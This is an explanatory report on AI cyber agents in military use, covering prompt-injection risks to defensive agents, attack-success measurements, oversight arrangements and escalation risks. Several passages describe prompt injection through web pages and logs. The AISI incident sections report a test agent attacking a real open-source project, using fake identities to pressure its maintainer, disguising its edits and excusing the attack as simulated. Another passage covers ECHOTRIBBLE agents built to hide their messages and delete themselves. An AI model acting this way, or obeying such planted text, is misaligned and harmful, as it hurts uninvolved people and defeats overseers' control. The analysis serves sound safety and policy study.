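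Planted text could also make the assistant steal data. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an agent that gathers reports on cyber threats from e-mails, internal documents and the open web. A hostile web page could contain instructions for it to collect log-in data and send them to an outside server. Keeping the agent on a classified network with no outside connection would prevent it from sending the data out, but false reports could still get in, because the army has to bring in outside material to learn anything.

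### Turning a defensive agent against its own network

A defensive agent can do harm even if no data leave the network, because it has the authority to disable accounts and disconnect machines. An intruder who can't reach an army's radio server might make the server look infected, for example by causing it to receive suspicious traffic. The agent would then disconnect it. The intruder could also try to make the agent ignore a real break-in by planting an instruction in a log.

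In August 2026, Wayne Sok, a product manager for the US Army's defensive cyber programmes, asked companies to help the Army use AI agents without widening the "attack surface", the points where an attacker could get in. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Sok said, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

Sok was speaking about Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. The Army wants a full record of every action, an "undo" function and a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds. Administrators would set how confident the system must be before it takes a given step.

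These controls would limit the damage from a mistake, but each has a weakness. Restoring a radio link doesn't undo the effects of the ten minutes a unit spent without one. A confidence threshold is weaker against deception than against chance errors, because an intruder who fakes the evidence may also raise the system's confidence.

### How well current defences work

Early tests of prompt injection used fixed lists of attacks, and by mid-2025 the leading models resisted most of them. But real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers who did the same later in 2025 raised success rates against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90 per cent.

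In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. All the models were vulnerable, but attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent). The organisers consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. Newer models are less vulnerable. When Google replayed attacks from the competition, fewer than 1 per cent worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

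A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

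If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have reached 78.6 per cent after eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded quickly on some tasks and almost always failed on others. An organisation therefore can't learn much about its own agent from an average, and has to test the agent on the tasks and tools it will use.

Training can help considerably. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trained an open model by giving it feedback on each token instead of on whole answers. An automated attacker called PISmith succeeded against it 9 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent against the best earlier defence of this kind. But such figures also depend on the attacker. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on another training method, ran PISmith against several defended models, and in most cases PISmith never had a success to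 learn from. The paper doesn't count this as proof of a strong defence, and calls resistance to adaptive attackers an open question.

The newest measurements, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, support that caution. Kurakin and colleagues set up 100 everyday tasks and had 16 cooperating AI agents search for text that would make a model take an unrelated, harmless action. In one task, the agents had to get a model that was booking a chemistry tutor to record somebody's blood pressure. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the test, and could make up to 320 attempts per task.

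| Model under attack | Tasks on which it resisted 150 attempts | Tasks on which it resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

When the attackers ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts on every task. An agent that passes its tests today may therefore become easier to hijack as attackers get better models, even if its owner changes nothing.

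Real products should do better than the models in the table. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally protect the Gemini models, and the attacks had a harmless goal, which models are less likely to resist. The attackers also saw how the model responded to each attempt, whereas someone who e-mails a stranger's agent usually doesn't. In a smaller test on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on, a version of the attack worked on 6 of 80 tasks within 25 attempts. Open-weight models offer less protection of this kind, since an attacker can download a copy and practise in private.

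No known method makes a language model reliably ignore planted instructions. David C advises owners to limit what a hijacked model could do, to watch for the failed tool calls that an attacker may cause while refining an attack, and not to use a model at all where they can't accept the remaining risk. An armed force could follow this advice by splitting the work between two systems. The first, an agent with no power to act, would read logs and enemy documents. It would pass its findings to the second only as fixed codes and machine numbers, which leave no room for an instruction. An intruder could still send false readings through those codes, so a technician would have to check an important machine before the second system disconnected it.

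## Unintended attacks, mistaken blame and escalation

A cyber operation can cause a crisis that nobody ordered. The agent may attack something outside its orders, or the damage may spread beyond the target. The victim may blame the wrong state, or mistake a spy for a saboteur. People have several chances to stop each of these:

| What goes wrong | How it grows into a crisis | Where people can stop it |
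|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its orders | It meets an obstacle, tries to get round it through a third party and attacks that party, which blames the agent's owner | Limits on what the agent can reach, live monitoring, caution on the victim's side |
| The effect spreads | Code copies itself from the target to connected networks and reaches countries outside the conflict | Tests before release, barriers between networks, prompt updates, offline backups |
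| The victim blames the wrong party | Clues point to an innocent state, leaders feel they must respond quickly, and they retaliate against it | Independent evidence, a call to the accused government, a delay before responding |
| The victim mistakes espionage for preparation | Defenders find an intruder in a vital network and get ready for war, which alarms the intruder's government | A ban on spying in the most sensitive networks, spare communication channels, reassurance |

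### The test agent that attacked a real project

In July 2026 AISI asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It allowed them to use the internet, mainly to download tools, and switched off the model makers' filters against hacking. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way in through the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

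The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents also reached outside systems in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests that summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

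Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the intended limits. But the model also went outside those limits in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such an instruction.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. No system monitored the agents as they worked. Two outsiders prevented harm by being cautious: the maintainer, and a member of the public who opened the suspicious code only in an isolated environment. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as warning that detecting such incidents afterwards will not be enough.

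AISI is part of the British government. If the agent had attacked a foreign defence ministry during a tense week, investigators who traced the attack to AISI's computers might reasonably have concluded that Britain had ordered it.

### Replays of the incident

In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. They started from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its code, using the summary of past work that an agent relies on during a long job. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, 25 times for each number of statements they tried.

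Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16 statements in its summary. Yet it seemed to interpret them correctly. When the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

An explicit order worked much better. When the summary also included a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is still a high rate for a weapon. If that rate held and the runs were independent, an armed force running 20 such agents would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one forbidden attack. But 25 runs are too few to establish the rate, and a real order would normally come from the user or the system's basic instructions, not from a summary.

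Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It pointed out, for example, that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was fake. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

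The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. They gave each model a hacking exercise to complete and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
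| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it expected the attack to fail. In the replays, where Mythos 5 had already done much of the preparation, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models in the main comparison that did not continue the attack in the replays.

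Anthropic's newer models appear much better behaved than Mythos 5, but they also far more often raised the possibility that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. Results also vary with the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1.

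OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than its two predecessors. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. But Mythos 5 made the same kind of claim about a real person, so an agent's belief that its target is fake is a poor justification for attacking it.

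Armed forces would have a harder problem than AISI because they want an agent that attacks, so they cannot simply train it to refuse. The agent has to distinguish an enemy's server from a neutral supplier's, and Mythos 5 got that kind of judgement wrong when the wrong answer helped it finish its task.

### How NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine

An operation can also cause a crisis when its operators choose the target themselves. On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. The hackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes, and they sent out NotPetya through the software's updates. NotPetya then copied itself between computers without human help, partly through a vulnerability that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying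 did not restore the data.

NotPetya spread abroad through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It could restore its central directory of users only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one computer that held a copy. NotPetya also hit the American drug company Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. US officials put the total damage at about $10 billion.

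Whether such a program spreads widely depends on how many others each infected computer infects. Call this number R:

R = computers reached × share that are vulnerable

If each infected computer reaches 50 others and 10 per cent of them are vulnerable, R is 5, and the sixth round alone adds 5⁶, or 15,625, infections. If barriers between networks cut the number reached to 5, R falls to 0.5. One infection then leads on average to only one more in total before the spread dies out, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on adds up to 1. Without those barriers, updates that cut the vulnerable share to 1 per cent would also lower R to 0.5.

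NotPetya spread indiscriminately, damaging computers at both a Ukrainian ministry and a Danish shipping company. An AI agent could check whose computer it had reached before damaging anything, which might reduce spillover. But it could also find new ways into networks that would have stopped a fixed program. Which effect is larger depends on how reliably the agent follows its limits, and the replays of the July incident give reason to doubt that it would.

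### Blaming the wrong party

In February 1998, while the US was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of US military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, the FBI traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. The strikes did not take place, for reasons unrelated to the intrusions, but during a crisis officials can mistake an unrelated break-in for the start of an enemy attack.

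Investigators usually start with technical clues, such as the intruders' tools and the servers they used. They compare these with earlier operations and look for a motive. Spies or informants may supply the best evidence, but a government may not want to reveal it. Leaders then have to decide how certain they need to be before they act.

A clue to who carried out a cyberattack is weak evidence if other attackers can easily copy it. Suppose officials think states A and B are equally likely to be responsible, and then find tools that A uses in 80 per cent of its operations. If B uses the same tools in only 2 per cent of its operations, A is 40 times as likely as B to be responsible, a probability of 98 per cent. If B copies A's tools in 40 per cent of its operations, A is only twice as likely, a probability of 67 per cent. Officials who then retaliated against A would have a one-in-three chance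 of attacking the wrong state.

AI is likely to weaken several of the usual clues to who carried out an attack. State hackers, criminals and amateurs can all run a public tool such as ARTEX, so finding it does little to identify who used it. Analysts have also used hackers' working hours and language mistakes to guess where they live, but an agent can work at any hour and write fluently in many languages. But unless attackers run their own models, an AI company may have records of what their agents did, as Anthropic had for the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025.

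Even if investigators identify the right country, they may misjudge its intentions. The AI agent that carried out the attack may have exceeded its instructions, or an outsider may have hijacked it. The US and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Such a delay gives investigators time to find mistakes. Meanwhile, a government can ask the accused state for an explanation, seek evidence from allies and repair its networks. It has much less time if it believes a military attack is about to follow.

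### Intruders in networks that serve nuclear forces

That belief is most dangerous when an intruder appears in a network that nuclear forces use. Nuclear and conventional forces are "entangled" when they depend on the same equipment. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect launches of both conventional and nuclear missiles, and some communication systems can carry orders to both kinds of forces.

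Suppose a state breaks into its rival's military satellite network to track troop movements. The rival also uses the network to send nuclear orders, and when it discovers the intruder, it cannot tell whether the intruder is a spy or a saboteur. The rival's leaders fear losing their ability to retaliate, so they move missiles out of their bases. The first state sees the missiles moving and raises its own alert level. Neither state intended a nuclear crisis, and each thinks the other started it.

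Published policies make such fears more serious. Since 2020, Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons have included attacks on state or military sites that would undermine its nuclear response. The wording does not restrict these to physical attacks.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the US, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After officers detect and assess a launch, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire before the missiles land. If a warning system or a communication link fails during that time, nobody can investigate the cause properly.

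A quick check can still prevent a disaster if it uses a separate source. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live US warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

AI agents could make such a misunderstanding more likely because they explore networks quickly and may not know what a machine is for. An agent that found a machine labelled "relay 14" would not know from the label that it carries nuclear orders. A government can forbid its agents from entering known nuclear networks, but rivals keep the boundaries of those networks secret. The government can protect itself more reliably by giving its own nuclear forces separate communication channels, so that an intruder in one channel does not threaten its ability to respond. Its leaders then have less reason to act before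 they understand what has happened.

### Could military cyber agents cause a catastrophe?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that fully autonomous military agents could cause a global disaster even without superintelligent AI. They use a definition of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, for whom the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 is near the lower end of the scale. Their argument has five steps:

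1. States will soon be able to build such agents. AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of an intrusion separately, and the main missing part is a reliable planner to combine them.
2. States will want them for attacks on power, fuel and water, because threats to these services put pressure on an enemy. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders or cuts off its networks.
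3. Competition will push states to use the agents before testing them fully, so a state may lose control of one.
4. An agent that has copied itself across many networks will be extremely hard to remove, because any surviving copy can rebuild the rest.
5. Since its makers designed it to attack vital services, a runaway agent could do catastrophic damage to them.

The first step looks stronger now than in 2025, because models have become much better at breaking into networks. But such an agent would also have to stay hidden, and models have improved little at that.

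Volt Typhoon's break-ins show that states want access to each other's infrastructure. The idea of a dead hand is less convincing. It can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes that it works, but a state that proves it can get into a power grid also helps the grid's owner fix the weakness. Dubber and Lazar make the same point in arguing that states cannot easily verify a ban on these agents.

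AISI's July test gives some support to the third step, since even careful testers let an agent go further than they intended. However, exceeding orders is a much less serious failure than escaping and resisting shutdown, and none of the agents tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

The size of AI models makes the fourth step difficult. NotPetya took up a few hundred kilobytes, but a capable AI model is far larger and needs powerful computers. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without anyone noticing in time. They also suggest that an agent could keep its full model on a few powerful machines and only small programs elsewhere. That would make the agent easier to hide, but defenders who found those few machines could disable the whole network. Splitting the model across many ordinary computers avoids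 this weakness but makes it slow and unreliable. Dubber and Lazar treat these as engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years, which is possible but unproven.

Critics may also doubt that an agent could cope with unfamiliar systems. Dubber and Lazar answer that network traffic follows fixed rules, so it is easier to interpret than a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya together caused more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt. These are good reasons to expect that an agent could keep working, but they do not show that it would recognise the right targets, because it could not tell from those rules whether a server's owner is a party to a war.

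The last step is the least certain because the agent would need detailed knowledge of each power station or waterworks. NotPetya is not known to have killed anyone, whereas the 2004 tsunami killed about 230,000 people. A blackout lasting several weeks across a large region could be far deadlier than NotPetya, but no cyber attack has come close to causing one.

The catastrophe happens only if all five steps hold. If each had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, and 3 per cent would still be alarming for a disaster on this scale. The argument is therefore a reason to prepare, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. Dubber and Lazar's main protections are separate networks for vital services, controls that staff can work by hand, and paper copies of essential records. These are also useful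 against human attackers.

### Why cyber attacks have rarely led to armed force

States have attacked each other through networks for decades, yet no cyber attack is publicly known to have started a war. After Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, hackers whom US officials linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks. The US and its allies answered NotPetya with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

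Cyber operations can replace force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and US forces reportedly carried out a cyber attack on Iranian military systems instead.

This restraint has several causes. Victims can usually repair the damage, and few people die. Governments can keep an attack secret, which spares them public pressure to retaliate. Attribution is slow, so anger has time to subside. States also avoid operations that seem likely to provoke a war, so most recorded operations are ones they had already judged to be safe.

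If operations become cheaper and more frequent, the past record could become a less reliable guide to the risk of escalation, even if each operation remained just as safe. If 1 serious operation in 10,000 leads to armed force, the annual risk is 1 per cent with 100 operations a year and 39 per cent with 5,000. Past experience can't rule out such a rate. If 500 operations have passed without an armed response, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95 per cent confidence.

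That calculation assumes that the extra operations are as dangerous as the old ones. Most of the extra ones may be thefts from companies and town councils, which governments tend to treat as crime or ordinary spying. A tenfold rise in such thefts would raise the risk of war much less than a few more intrusions into missile forces.

Speed weakens the restraint more directly. If an agent can disable an air-defence network within hours, the victim may have to respond before it knows who is responsible. An agent that chooses its own route may also attack something that no official has judged safe to attack. The past record is still good evidence about peacetime spying and crime, but it is much weaker evidence about fast agents operating near military networks during a crisis, because there have been almost no such cases.

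### Simulated nuclear crises

Real cases are rare, so some researchers study crises through games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The scenarios included disputes over resources, threats to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike.

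Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Then, at the same time, each announced an intention and secretly picked an action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

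The table counts how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents in the game escalated its severe but lesser choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

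GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances without a deadline but in all eight with one. A deadline meant that the result became final after a certain turn, not that the model had only minutes to think. A player who was behind therefore risked little by escalating on the last turn, whereas a real leader would have to live with the consequences. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the deadline's effect.

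The games do not show how likely states are to use nuclear weapons. No people played them for comparison, every game had a winner, and one leader's role specified a risk-taking personality. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike* (2026) adds that all the games were in English. Payne accepts that researchers need to calibrate such simulations against human reasoning before using them to study real strategy.

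They are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did include people. It found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Small changes in the description of a situation may also alter a model's advice, so an adviser that seems cautious in one exercise may not be in the next.

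In the 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory option they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7 per cent of their moves. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, by contrast, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the US secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

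## How armed forces authorise and limit AI cyber agents

An armed force that wants its agents to stay out of a rival's nuclear networks has to build that limit into its orders or its software. US forces already need an order before they attack a foreign network. But those orders are written for trained people to carry out, and the US Army now wants agents to do part of the work.

### Who approves a military cyber operation

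CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* explains that US offensive cyber operations have traditionally relied on either Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military and Cyber Command in particular, or Title 50, which covers the intelligence agencies. Since 2018 a classified presidential order, NSPM-13, has let the president delegate approval of some military operations to the defence secretary, so that the White House need not review each one. Under US doctrine, defenders can usually hunt for intruders in the Pentagon's own networks on a standing order, but an attack in a foreign network needs its own order. The Pentagon must also notify Congress of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours afterwards.

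Whoever approves an attack needs to know which system it will affect, for how long, and who else depends on that system. They also need to know whether the attack would expose an access that spies still use, or disrupt another agency's operation in the same network. An agent could take over some of the resulting decisions more easily than others:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What an agent could do |
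|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack at all | The president, or someone with delegated authority | Supply information only |
| Which system to attack | A commander, advised by lawyers and intelligence officers | Propose targets |
| What else might fail | Planners | Map the connections, perhaps without knowing what each machine is for |
| Which route to take | Operators | Choose it step by step |
| When to cause the effect | A commander or operator, within the order | Act on a preset trigger |
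| Whether to stop | A commander or operator | Stop itself, if it recognises the problem |

Choosing the route is the easiest decision to hand over to an agent, because agents are already good at finding a way through a network. But the agent in AISI's July 2026 test made a mistake in choosing its route when it tried to go through an uninvolved software project.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

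Suppose an agent has to shut down the computers of an enemy fuel depot, and takes 1,200 actions in an hour.

An officer could approve each action, which people often call keeping a human in the loop. At 20 seconds per action, this would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the officer would probably stop reading the requests closely long before the end. Requiring approval only for the 30 most serious actions would take ten minutes. But if the agent selects those 30, it may leave out an action against a hospital server that it thinks belongs to the depot.

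The officer could instead watch the agent and stop it if necessary, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. The number of actions the agent takes after its first mistake is then

actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute will take 100 in the five minutes an officer needs to respond. That delay may be acceptable if the agent is only reading files, but not if it is deleting them.

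Finally, the officer could set limits in advance, such as a list of permitted networks and an end time, and let the agent work alone. This suits an agent that cannot communicate, but the limits cover only the problems their author thought of. In July, for example, AISI did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. However, the January 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and the 2012 original had a similar exclusion. The directive would therefore not require senior review of a cyber agent that shuts down a power station, although it would for a new drone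 that selects and attacks people by itself.

Even the directive's central term, "autonomous weapons", is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because nobody can agree on what the term means. A better definition would still not cover cyber agents unless the Pentagon also removed the exclusion.

Cyber agents are still subject to other rules, including the law of war, legal reviews of new weapons, and the orders and rules of engagement for each operation. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, defended relying on existing military rules, rather than new AI policies, to govern the risk to civilian systems. If the command trained a model to hack a whole country, he said, "we know going in about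 hospitals, schools and so on".

Novotny is right that the law protects a hospital whether a person or an agent attacks it. But a force can know that a country has hospitals without knowing which servers they use. A force that accepts the law can still break it, as shown by the strike on the school in Minab, which probably resulted from outdated data.

### Task Force Lexington and Project Griffin

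Cyber Command's budget request for AI in cyber operations grew almost 28-fold in a year, to $138 million for fiscal 2027. The command is using its first dedicated AI money to try commercial products and build systems that let operators switch between models, including Chinese ones. Switching protects the command if a supplier withdraws, but the results of a safety test on one model may not apply to the next, since models behaved very differently in AISI's simulations.

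Ronzelle Green, an intelligence official, became the command's chief AI officer in September. Several people told Matishak that one of Green's priorities should be to bring together the command's scattered AI projects.

The Army's best-documented project is Task Force Lexington, which Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026 with nearly a dozen civilians and service members under a colonel. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the task force gives each agent a job that a person already does, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. The agent first works in a sandbox, a closed trial network. People check its work and retrain it, and over time they let it into the Army's part of the Pentagon network. By October the task force had mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents.

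Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, says the task force gradually reduces the guardrails as it learns. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides when an agent may do a task alone. In August, Eubank told DefenseScoop that people were still responsible for all risk (*Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). In October, he said that all work still had a human in the loop.

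That phrase can describe very different arrangements. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. People have close control if they also approve each important action, but if the daily check is the main control, they are reviewing work the agents have already done.

Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent would be roughly 60 times as fast. But if a person needs a tenth of the original time, 12.5 days, to check the result, the job takes 14.5 days and is about nine times as fast as before. Most of that time is human checking, so a commander who wants more speed will want to loosen the checks.

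The evidence for loosening the limits may be weaker than it looks. Eubank said in October that none of the agents had strayed. If an agent has done 300 tasks without straying, its true rate of straying could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. The record also comes from supervised work under tight limits, so it may not predict how the agents will behave under looser ones. The board could reduce this problem by treating each loosening as a new trial and letting people outside the command check the results.

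Project Griffin, the Army's plan for agents that defend its networks, has moved faster than many military purchases. The Army asked companies for ideas in August and received more than 100 submissions. It had cut these to ten, then two, by 12 October, when officials said they would name the winners that week. Task Force Secure, a separate group within Army Cyber Command, will run the system.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

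Army Cyber Command wants its ECHOTRIBBLE programme to produce AI agents that can attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed details of the programme from documents written for potential contractors. The documents describe agents that move through networks by themselves and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or deleting them.

Public records confirm much of this. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks with no outside connection. Slides from a June event for companies show the software landing on a laptop, finding other devices nearby and making copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The Army's technology centre and its partner received 65 proposals and chose one on 8 October, but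 did not name the company.

The slides gave a delivery date of about 23 November for the prototype, some six months after the start of work. But the contract was still to come in October, so six months of work would run until at least spring 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog post summarising Biddle's article, adds that the agents would report back as little as possible, hide any messages they had to send and effectively destroy themselves afterwards. Stealth of this kind makes supervision harder. Suppose an operation lasts 30 days, the agent can receive orders only when it reports, and defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each report:

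| Agent reports | Number of reports | Chance that defenders notice none | Longest wait for an order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 4 | 96% | 7 days |
| Daily | 30 | 74% | 1 day |
| Hourly | 720 | 0.07% | 1 hour |

An agent that must stay hidden for a month therefore has to work mostly within limits set in advance. The documents mention "predefined triggers" that would determine what the agents attack and where. If an agent deletes itself without sending a log, its owner may never learn what else it did, and could not prove to an injured third country that the damage was an accident.

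ECHOTRIBBLE is difficult to reconcile with Novotny's statement to Axios in April that Cyber Command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". The Army may add controls before it uses the agents. It did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

### The argument over speed

Commanders say that people can no longer keep up. Breaking Defense describes an exercise in which executives from 14 technology companies and officials from Cyber Command imagined a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. An enemy's AI launched repeated waves of attacks, adapting each time to the Army's defences. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* quotes Eubank as saying afterwards, "Speed wins, scale decides." In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), he warned that if AI only assists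 people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe". One suggestion from the exercise was that the Army might accept more risk in wartime than in peacetime.

The exercise was about defence, where this argument is strongest, because a defender cannot choose when the attack comes. Someone planning an attack can often spend another day checking the route, but not if, for example, a stolen password will expire tomorrow or an air-defence radar threatens aircraft already on their way.

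David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". His opposition is unsurprising because he founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but he is right that AI systems have attacked unintended targets.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, objected that an agent pursuing an enemy could also disable an American water company if the enemy were controlling its operations from a hacked computer there. Such hijacked machines are common, and an agent would often encounter them before reaching its target. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation said that current models lack the knowledge of the world that a soldier uses to recognise when an action is a bad idea.

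None of these objections rules out agents for every military task. They apply least to an agent that searches the Army's own logs and most to one that copies itself through foreign networks without reporting back.

### The Pentagon cyber strategy and the drone command

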